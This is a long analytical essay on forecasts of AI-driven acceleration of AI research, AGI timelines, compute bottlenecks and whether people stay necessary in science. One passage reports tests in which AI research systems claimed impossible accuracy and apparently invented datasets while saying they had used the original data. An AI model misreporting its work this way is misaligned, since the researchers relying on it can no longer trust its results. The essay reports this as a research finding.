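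One reply to the objection is that better researchers waste fewer experiments, since they catch bugs before a run starts and stop bad runs early. More efficient software also reduces the compute needed for an experiment at a given level of ability, although this doesn't help if the experiments have to keep up with ever larger models. The supply of chips can also grow, because better AI brings in more money to buy them. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a larger version of their model. It is slower than the software loop because it requires building data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

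A related objection about training is that many improvements to AI software help mainly in very large models, as Hans Gundlach and colleagues found. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case in which ability equals training compute multiplied by either *A* or training compute, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of training compute, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles ability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing unless training compute also increases. They also suggest a less discouraging explanation for the finding, which is that researchers may have found ideas that work at large scale because they expected computing power to keep growing. If it stopped growing, researchers would look for other ideas.

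Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, considers limited computing power and finds no bottleneck that would definitely slow progress. The evidence seems too thin for that much confidence. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* better reflects what is known. It acknowledges that nobody knows how research behaves when talent far exceeds computing power, and says it "could fizzle out completely for lack of compute, or it could go vertical."

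To narrow this down, Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare what they achieve. This would be expensive with people but cheaper with AI agents. Giving some teams a thousand times as many agents as others, but the same computing power for experiments, would test the range where the elasticity matters most.

### Is the loop already strong enough?

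AI doesn't yet do all the research, so *R* doesn't rise in step with *A*. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how much research effort each improvement adds in practice. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where tripling software efficiency adds about seven points. With a ratio of 1, the loop sustains itself if those seven points also triple research effort, which requires each point to add roughly 15%.

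The estimate of the actual figure is based on a survey in which Anthropic staff said that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Spreading this gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and Claude Opus 4.8 gives about 9% per point, which is too little for the loop to sustain itself.

The fourfold gain is very probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. In another METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If those gains were spread over the same 16 points, the loop would need to be about 3.5 to 7 times as strong. Naam reaches a similar conclusion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, putting the shortfall at 5 to 10 times.

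Other plausible inputs move the result in the opposite direction. If *λ*/*β* is 1.9, the top of the range in the 22-author paper, the threshold drops from 15% to about 8%, which the loop already exceeds. An average over the whole period also hides any recent strengthening of the loop. The later jump from 6 to 12 times in Anthropic's staff polls, taken at face value, would exceed the original 15% threshold if the two models behind those figures were less than about 4.5 points apart.

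Two of the economists, in a note for METR (2026), call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is a reason to doubt that AI progress could already speed up on its own, but it is little help in predicting 2028 because the quantity it measures has been rising.

Chan and colleagues consider what would happen after AI research is fully automated. According to GovAI's summary of their reasoning, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today, and because AI systems can be copied, automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026) reports that their paper cites models in which progress reaches ten times today's pace within a year and a half of full automation.

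In the simple equation, the pace of the speed-up depends heavily on the ratio. With *β* = 1 and software that starts out tripling each year, a tenfold speed-up takes about 11 months if the ratio is 1.9, a year and a half if it is 1.55, and four years if it is 1.2. The software would also have to become 100,000 times as efficient at a ratio of 1.2, compared with 13 times at 1.9. Some parts of the software can't improve that much. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

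The 22 authors acknowledge that hardware limits, the difficulty of full automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion, as InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports. Their paper is compatible with the economists', because a feedback loop that is too weak to cause an explosion while people supply most of the ideas could become strong enough once people no longer need to.

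### Cotra's extrapolation

The boldest recent argument starts from METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works back from that figure to how much AI must be helping each researcher:

1. **Software.** AI gets better through both better software and more training compute. If training compute didn't speed up, software must account for the whole acceleration. Cotra estimates that software progress would have to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens this to 2 to 3 times for uncertainty.
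2. **Labour.** Software progress needs both researchers and experiments. She assumes that they matter equally and have an elasticity of substitution of 1. The gain in labour must then be the square of the gain in software progress, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. **Harder ideas.** Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. This brings her estimate to about 10 times.

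Cotra compares this to researchers who live through ten days for every day that passes outside. She notes that her figure is close to the 12-fold gain in Anthropic's internal polls. The match isn't strong support, because the polls are weak evidence and different assumptions would have given Cotra a different number. For example, if the two losses in OpenAI's survey, 40% of headcount and 30% of computing power, would be equally harmful, computing power matters somewhat more than labour, and step 2 gives 5 to 14 times instead of 4 to 9.

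If the figure is roughly right, however, it weakens the compute objection. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, adding labour alone could at most double research effort. A two- to threefold gain in software progress, if AI caused it, is hard to reconcile with that limit.

The argument for superintelligence then assumes that the acceleration compounds. A simplified model, not Cotra's own, shows how this can put the date within a year. If every doubling of the pace requires the same amount of AI progress and the last doubling took a year, then at the new pace the next takes six months, the one after that takes three, and all the remaining doublings fit within a year. But if each doubling required twice as much progress as the one before, every doubling would take a year and nothing dramatic would happen in 2027.

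The result also depends heavily on the starting figure. METR's range for the acceleration is 1.3 to 3 times. If the pace rose by that much in one year, the same calculation would reach its endpoint after about 3.3 years with the lowest figure and six months with the highest. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz makes this point in general terms and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility.

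The published data don't show that the acceleration is compounding. A single step up in pace would fit METR's two straight lines as well as a pace that is still rising. According to The Indian Express, METR says AI's contribution grew over the period, though outsiders can't check this. METR also saw no sign of major bottlenecks in the next 12 months. Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

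Cotra acknowledges most of these problems. She calls the extrapolation naive, says the true gain in labour could be substantially more or less than tenfold, and notes that she did not see the unredacted report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as saying the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence." Her argument makes superintelligence within a year or two a serious possibility, but not the most likely outcome, because almost no public evidence supports the crucial assumption about compounding.

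### Whether language models are the right starting point

Everything so far assumes that better versions of today's AI could eventually do all of AI research. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, as the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. He argues that a system trained mainly on text doesn't learn how the physical world behaves, so it can't predict the consequences of its actions well enough to plan. He favours systems that learn this from video and other sensory data.

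If LeCun is right, *A* in the growth equation could rise for a long time without leading to superintelligence, because language models might become extremely efficient at what they already do and still lack some ability that superintelligence needs. This year's mathematical proofs make it hard to argue that systems built on language models can't sustain long chains of reasoning. They are much weaker evidence that these systems can understand the physical world, because proving a theorem doesn't require a system to learn how objects respond to its actions.

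According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, companies can generate unlimited practice material in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers, but they can't do this for most other work. The article suggests that AI will probably need new paradigms to learn from far fewer examples.

The usual reply is that automated AI researchers could discover the missing approach themselves. They would not need to match humans at everything, only to be good enough at AI research to invent something better than a language model. This is possible, but inventing a new kind of AI is harder than improving an existing one, and it depends on new ideas, which are currently AI's weakest point. People still come up with most of the ideas at OpenAI. LeCun's objection is therefore a better argument that superintelligence will take longer than that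 it is impossible, especially over thirty years, in which people could also find the new approach.

### From AI research to other sciences

Superintelligence covers essentially all cognitive tasks, so an AI that is superhuman only at AI research is not yet superintelligent. Aschenbrenner expects this gap to close quickly, with superintelligent systems turning to other fields, solving robotics and making dramatic leaps across science and technology within years.

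Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow abilities, which help to improve AI software, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop in which AI improves AI software can continue even if only the narrow abilities improve. Progress could therefore accelerate in AI research, programming and mathematics, where results are easy to check, but much less in other fields. They consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

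*The AI Folks Don't Seem to Understand Intelligence*, an opinion piece in News India Times, argues that intelligence is worth less where feedback is slow. Its main example is the Manhattan Project. The laboratory at Los Alamos, which had some of the best physicists alive, accounted for 4% of the project's cost, while the plants that made uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. Even if superintelligent physicists had made the laboratory's work free, 96% of the cost would have remained. But the plants also depended on science, and a better way to separate uranium could have made them much cheaper, so the laboratory's share of the cost understates what better thinking might have saved.

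How much automated AI research would help other fields probably depends on what the AI researchers discover. A faster way to run existing models would make AI scientists cheaper to run without making them better at biology. A method that let AI learn from a few dozen examples, as people often can, would help in almost every field, especially those such as medicine, where data are scarce and expensive. Cunningham and colleagues mention this kind of discovery as a way for narrow progress to become broad.

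A system with such a method would still have to wait for physical experiments. It would also need to learn which questions matter in fields where the answer takes years to emerge. A superhuman AI researcher might manage this too, for instance by learning general principles of good research from fields with fast feedback. An early test would be to check whether an AI that had improved mainly through AI research also chose better experiments in a field it had not trained on, such as ecology.

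## What dates forecasters give and how they reach them

Published forecasts for human-level or superhuman AI range from 2027 to the end of the century. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, which explains some of this range, but much of it arises because they are predicting different events, from AI that replaces the researchers at one company to AI that could do every job in the economy.

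The longest series of forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the main results. The dates in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) come from a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events). Anyone can post a forecast on the website Metaculus, and the Metaculus dates below come from its list of AGI questions as of July 2026. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, revised its dates on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

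In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a date, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (2026). Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three in an interview published on 16 November, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* (2026). *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American adults and the staff of Anthropic, which published the study. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) discusses the forecast in the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report*.

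| Date made | Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | AI Impacts, 1,580 researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| December 2024 | The same researchers | Every occupation can be automated | 50% by 2098 |
| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
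| April–May 2026 | The same panel, superforecasters | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| May 2026 | Jack Clark | AI builds its own successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus, about 1,800 people | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus, about 1,900 people | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
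| September 2026 | OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a goal, not a forecast) |
| October 2026 | *State of AI Report* | AGI, with no definition | 2027 |
| October 2026 | Sacher and colleagues | AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 39% of US adults and 91% of Anthropic staff expect it by 2030 |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | The same authors | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
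| November 2026 | Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
| November 2026 | Paul Christiano | Superintelligence strong enough to overthrow governments | About one in three within a year |

### Every task by 2042, every occupation by 2098

For its latest survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences or journals in 2023. About 10% replied. AI Impacts has long asked its questions in two ways. In the previous round, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, half of the participants gave the number of years until they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of an event, and the other half gave the chance of it happening within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Its headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

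The forecast year for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. The forecast date for automating every occupation has also moved earlier, but it is still 2098.

The two dates contradict each other. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should not be later. AI Impacts says it isn't clear why the gap is so large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes it to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as ability. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey, describes the event as all occupations becoming "fully automatable", which requires only ability. Respondents may think of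 desk work when asked about "every task" and of plumbers and surgeons when asked about "every occupation".

The occupation date is also much less stable than the task date. In the 2023 survey, the average chance for tasks rose from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, or two percentage points a year. For occupations it rose from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, or about half a point a year. If everyone became ten points more confident, the task date would move about five years earlier and the occupation date about twenty. The occupation date's fall from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey therefore doesn't necessarily mean that expert opinion changed dramatically.

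Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the survey, because those companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts found its participants. If these staff expect faster progress than academics do, the survey's dates are later than those the whole field would give. The answers are also almost two years old. In December 2024, the time horizons METR measured were still under an hour.

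### What 80% and 2050 add up to

The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The date of 2050 applies only if that happens. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly

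0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4,

or 40%, and not the even odds that "median 2050" suggests. The panel also gave 2039 and 2065 as the years with a 25% and a 75% chance, so the same multiplication works for other dates:

| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2056 | about 60% | about 48% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The figures for 2056 are estimates based on the chance rising evenly between 2050 and 2065. At that rate, it reaches 50% in about 2057, just after the thirty-year window closes.

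These overall figures are approximate because the median of a product is not generally the product of the medians. Suppose that the panel had three members:

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 99% | 90% | 89% |
| Ben | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Chloe | 30% | 50% | 15% |

The medians of the first two columns are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the median of the members' own overall chances is 16%. Multiplying the medians would work if ranking the members by how likely they think AGI is gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how soon they expect it. That is probably close to true of a real panel, though only the individual answers could confirm it.

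Panelists also forecast what the panel will say, which is not quite the same as whether AGI will exist. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* describes an earlier question of this kind, which offered three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid) and no option to reject all three. Comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* record that it reworded its findings after critics objected that it had treated forecasts of other people's answers as probabilities. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 25% for rapid while believing the chance is 0%. The AGI question is better because it asks for the chance that a majority agrees, but experts could still argue for years about whether a system qualifies.

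The median also doesn't show how much the experts differ. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Superforecasters gave almost the same answers on AGI as the experts. They earned their reputation on questions that usually resolve within a year or two, which let them learn from their mistakes. Nobody has had that kind of practice with AGI. Discussion can partly make up for this, but it won't reveal a wrong assumption that everyone shares. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts spent four months on questions about catastrophic risks and deliberated in several stages.

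### How definitions move the date

On Metaculus, people can update their forecasts at any time, and the site gives recent forecasts more weight when it combines them. Participants volunteer, so the site may attract people who already expect AGI soon, and they face no penalty for a bad forecast until the question closes. The site's dates for two kinds of general AI are four years apart. The later date is for a system that must, among other things, be able to assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, and this manual skill requirement explains at least some of the gap.

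The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026 and defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said AGI by this definition already exists, and another 24.3% expected it within two years. However, 52.4% thought AGI still needed a fundamental breakthrough. Only 5.9% said superintelligence exists, while 12.7% thought it could take more than 25 years. With so few respondents, each percentage could easily be off by several points.

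The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines its milestones by what a company would choose. An Automated Coder exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists at roughly the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers with no AI. That company could easily still get better results from using both, so a Superhuman AI Researcher wouldn't by itself make people redundant, even in AI research.

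The *State of AI Report* avoids these complications by not defining AGI, which makes its forecast impossible to score, even though Benaich grades his forecasts every year. By his count, two of the previous year's ten came true, five partly did and three failed. Lee points out that Benaich will have to decide in October 2027 what "AGI 2027" meant.

### Extending a trend

The simplest way to forecast a date is to extend a measured trend. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumes that the length of task AI can complete 80% of the time doubles every 170 days, and concludes that AI will manage month-long tasks after four years, in about 2029. Four years allow about 8.6 doublings, a 385-fold increase, so if a month is 160 working hours, the starting task length is about 25 minutes.

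The projected date changes quickly with new data. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about three hours in March 2026, which leaves only 5.7 doublings. These would take until late 2028 at 170 days each, or until early 2028 at the 4.2 months each that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated.

This method assumes that the trend will continue. Redwood doubts in its own forecast that anyone can confidently extend it over four years, because growth in computing power will probably slow and progress could also speed up. The method also assumes that the tasks resemble the work in question, but a month-long task that a program can score is easier than a month of research in which nobody knows what would count as an answer, as the agents' six-day research runs showed.

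Many experts seem to expect the trend to slow. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert thought AI would reach eight hours by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. Reaching eight hours takes 2.4 doublings, which would happen by mid-2027 at either of the rates above. Mythos doubled the horizon before the survey closed.

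### Simulating many futures

The AI Futures Project uses a more elaborate method, which models AI research as a set of equations. The model is similar to the growth equation for AI software but has many more parts, including research taste. Nobody knows the right values for most of the numbers in these equations, so the model draws each one from a range, calculates when AI would reach a milestone, and repeats this many times. The forecast is the median of the resulting dates.

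After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that matched it, in which AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. In those futures, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. The median is later if the futures must also match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May.

Even under Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive in the group, fewer than 4% of the simulated futures had a speed-up that large by November. The few futures left have unusual values for the uncertain numbers, so a forecast based on them depends heavily on how the modellers chose the ranges for those numbers.

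The group also tried simpler methods. Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste gives July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its work AI does gives late 2027. Self-reported productivity gains give mid-2028. These dates are close together, but they rely largely on evidence about one company, so a mistake in that evidence would shift them all in the same direction.

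A surprising measurement can also mean that the measurement is wrong. Suppose that a speed-up this large had a 4% chance beforehand, that METR would report one 80% of the time if it were real, and that it would mistakenly report one 10% of the time if it weren't. The chance that the speed-up is real is then

0.04 × 0.8 / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%.

METR's error rate is unknown, and the forecasters could reasonably reply that the 4% came from a model they now distrust. With a starting chance of 20%, the result is 67%, which still supports a smaller revision than the group made. Mowshowitz's view is in between. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nobody had come close to a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028, even without any effort to slow down.

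The group also bases its dates on there being no such effort. Companies have already held back some models. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence lab, says Meta delayed the launch of its Muse model for months to put safety first.

### Dates from people in the companies

People at AI companies can see models that nobody else can test, but they also have money and reputations at stake. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) lists exaggeration "in service of relevance or funding" as one possible explanation for the November forecasts, along with the forecasters being badly wrong or being right. Anthropic's shares began trading that month, 17% above their offer price.

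A financial motive would explain some statements better than others. Christiano, for example, called for a pause in research that makes AI more capable, and a pause would hurt the company whose foundation he helps govern. He based his one-in-three chance on the hundreds of recent mathematical results and on METR's estimate, and outsiders can at least partly assess both.

Wang also says superintelligence is very close. In ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he argues that AI research is "much less intellectually demanding than solving the Riemann Hypothesis", so AI mainly lacks context and specialist know-how. He underrates how much the two jobs differ. The Riemann hypothesis is a precise statement, and a computer could check a proof of it, whereas an AI researcher has to decide what is worth trying. People at OpenAI still mostly make that decision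 themselves.

OpenAI's date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher is a goal rather than a forecast. OpenAI also uses its own measurements to judge whether it has met its goals. In September it announced on that basis that it had reached its earlier goal of an "automated research intern", although people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, suggests a rough correction for claims from company leaders. He finds that, over the previous 18 months, what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. If OpenAI's 18-month target for an automated researcher also took one to three times as long as planned, the researcher would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031. The same correction may not apply, since it is much easier to predict six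 months ahead than 18.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Early AI researchers were far too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 39 years later, and it arguably took 68 years to develop an AI system that could find and prove a major theorem without mathematical guidance. In his 1965 paper, Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

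Recent forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | Achieved in July 2025 |
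| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| An unsolved maths problem, such as a Millennium problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | 2026 |

The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) published the Olympiad figures, and the rest are in Todd's review. Todd was more optimistic than the average expert about both tests, so the average expert's forecasts were even further off.

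Todd chose these questions himself, and most are about test scores and revenue during an unusually fast 18 months. Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Their worst errors were therefore about what AI can do in a test, but a forecast of autonomous science also depends on how soon laboratories can use such abilities.

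The mathematical forecast is the most striking failure. The date of about 2054 comes from the same survey that gave 2042 for machines doing every task better than people. Those tasks include solving unsolved maths problems, so the researchers' answers were inconsistent even before the event proved them wrong. Murphy and colleagues asked an easier question and got closer. Their median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040, an average of about four points a year. The Riemann proof meets that description whether or not the Clay Institute awards its prize. Todd had given 7% for a solution by the end of 2027.

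The 28-year error in the mathematics forecast mainly shows that researchers who publish on AI can be wrong by decades about a particular ability. It doesn't justify moving every other date 28 years earlier, which would put machines better than people at everything in 2014. Mathematical proofs can be checked reliably and the work needs no equipment, so mathematics is the kind of field in which AI should beat expectations by the most.

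### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known recent forecast, is a month-by-month story of how AI might take over AI research. In one ending the companies race ahead, and in the other they slow down. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI to take over the research, but many readers took it as the year by which this would probably have happened. If the chance is 20% in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, then 2027 is the most likely year, but the total reaches 50% only in 2030.

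In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that events had moved at 70% to 90% of the story's pace, which put the world roughly two to five months behind after 16 months. Revenue was ahead of the story, which has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. In November, after METR's report, the group calculated that AI was speeding up AI research as much as it does in the story five months later. The August judgement covered many kinds of progress, so the world could be behind on most of them in August and still be ahead on this one in November.

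According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* (2026), Eli Lifland's median forecast for AI that outperforms top experts was 2033 in July 2025. He moved it to 2035 that November because of early results from the new model, and left it there in January 2026. The group then moved its forecasts earlier. By April, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's had shifted similarly. Both changed little in August. In November, Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher fell from about 2030 to 2027. He now puts the chance that AI will outperform top experts before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, ten months after he gave 2035 as the median.

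The group has revised its forecast in both directions, which suggests it is following the evidence rather than defending its famous title. But a median that moves about seven years in ten months is a weak basis for planning, and it could move back just as far if METR's estimate turns out to be too high.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study of a milder forecast, which asked for the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20% and superforecasters 8%. That would require three times the old pace for two years. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is twice the old pace, with an upper limit of three times, so the event looks more likely than it did, but it hasn't happened yet.

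### What the dates imply for science by 2056

None of these forecasters was asked when most new scientific results would come from research that no person directed. Their dates bear on that question to different degrees:

| Forecast | What it covers | What it implies for 2056 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | Science directly, though one discovery is enough and people may help | AI would meet the narrow reading at most |
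| AI successor, automated AI researcher or Superhuman AI Researcher, 2027–2028 | Autonomous research in one field | Other fields would have more than 25 years to follow |
| Automated Coder, 2028 | Programming only | Faster software for scientists, who could still lead |
| Expert panel's AGI, median 2050 if before 2100 | Nearly all desk work, including the thinking in science | About 48% |
| Metaculus' general AI, 2032 | A fixed list of tests | AGI by then very likely, but science isn't on the list |
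| Every task, 2042 | All of science, including laboratory work | More likely than not |
| Every occupation, 2098 | The same | Less likely than not |

The expert panel's definition allows a system to qualify as AGI while failing at 10% of the tasks in every occupation. In a scientist's job, that 10% could include choosing the question and deciding whether the answer is good enough, in which case science would remain human-led after AGI arrived. The definition also excludes physical experiments.

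Sacher and colleagues ask the question closest to science, and the answers differ widely between groups. Only 5% of American workers think AI could do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, but over half of Anthropic's staff think so about their own jobs. The staff use the strongest models every day. They also work in a field where AI is unusually helpful, and may expect biology to follow the same course as programming.

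The forecast for 2056 depends much less on whether the 2027 date is right than on whether skill in AI research carries over to fields with slow experiments. If the AI Futures Project's date is ten years too early, a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in 2037, which still leaves 19 years for the other sciences. No survey or model in the table estimates whether the skill will carry over.

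## Whether people keep a necessary role in science

Someone who says that science will always need people may mean that AI will never be able to do some part of research, that people will improve the results even if AI can do every part, or that people ought to stay in charge however capable AI becomes. People can easily mistake evidence for one of these claims for evidence for another. For example, a mathematician who finds an AI proof unsatisfying has a reason to want human mathematicians, but her reaction doesn't show that AI needs their help.

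The claims also affect the forecast differently. If AI can never do some part of research, it cannot replace human-led science, even in the narrow sense, wherever that part matters. If people always add something, they never become redundant, though machines could still produce most new results. Whether people should stay in charge does not affect what AI could do by 2056, but it may determine what actually happens.

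### What AI may never be able to do

If people keep a necessary role in science, it will most likely be choosing important questions and judging what results mean. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a review of AI tools at eight stages of academic research, concludes that they are increasingly good at producing research but less reliable at verifying its scientific meaning. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues found this weakness when they tested two AI research systems on data with deliberately added noise. The AI Scientist-v2 sometimes reported 95% or even 100% accuracy, which the noise made impossible, according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*. Both systems also sometimes seemed to invent datasets and then report that they had used the original one.

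Failures like these can't show that AI will always fail, since a better system may not repeat them. To show that, someone would have to name something that research requires and a computer can't have. David Leslie, who directs ethics research at The Alan Turing Institute in London, comes closest to doing so. He describes science as a shared social practice in which people interpret, negotiate and discover, and which depends on their values and biases. He told Undark that a predictive model is "just getting a small slice" of that practice. For instance, the published record may not show which questions nobody studied because the people who needed the answers had no say.

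An ability that AI lacks keeps people necessary only if research can't succeed without it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, gives an example where research could succeed without it. His group in Cambridge has tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by working out how people prove them. Language models can now prove such theorems without the group's insights, and he says one of the main motivations for the work has disappeared.

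Leslie could reply that proving theorems is a small part of science. Whether to study a neglected disease depends on what people care about, which intelligence alone can't settle. But people can express such priorities as goals without doing the research themselves. Some value judgements, such as how much risk to accept in a drug trial, only come up during the research, and nobody can list them all beforehand. Leslie's argument therefore supports regular human review better than human scientists at every step.

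In his newsletter Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith accepts that research may still need people for long-term conceptual thinking. He would bet against this lasting much longer, but adds that "it might be true for a long time." Present evidence doesn't seem to support a much firmer prediction.

### What the chess teams showed

The claim that people will keep adding value has been tested in chess. In 1998 Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which each could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The programs caught tactical mistakes for both players, which took away much of Kasparov's advantage.

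An online chess tournament in 2005 allowed any combination of people and machines. The entrants included grandmasters working with computers and the supercomputer Hydra. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three ordinary computers. Kasparov attributed their success to their skill in deciding what the programs should examine and how to use the answers.

The date when teams of people and chess programs lost their advantage is less clear. In a 2014 tournament, teams won 53 games and programs playing alone won 42, although those totals depend on how many of each took part. By 2017 a program playing alone, Zor, had won a similar event. People therefore probably still improved the teams' play for 15 to 20 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997.

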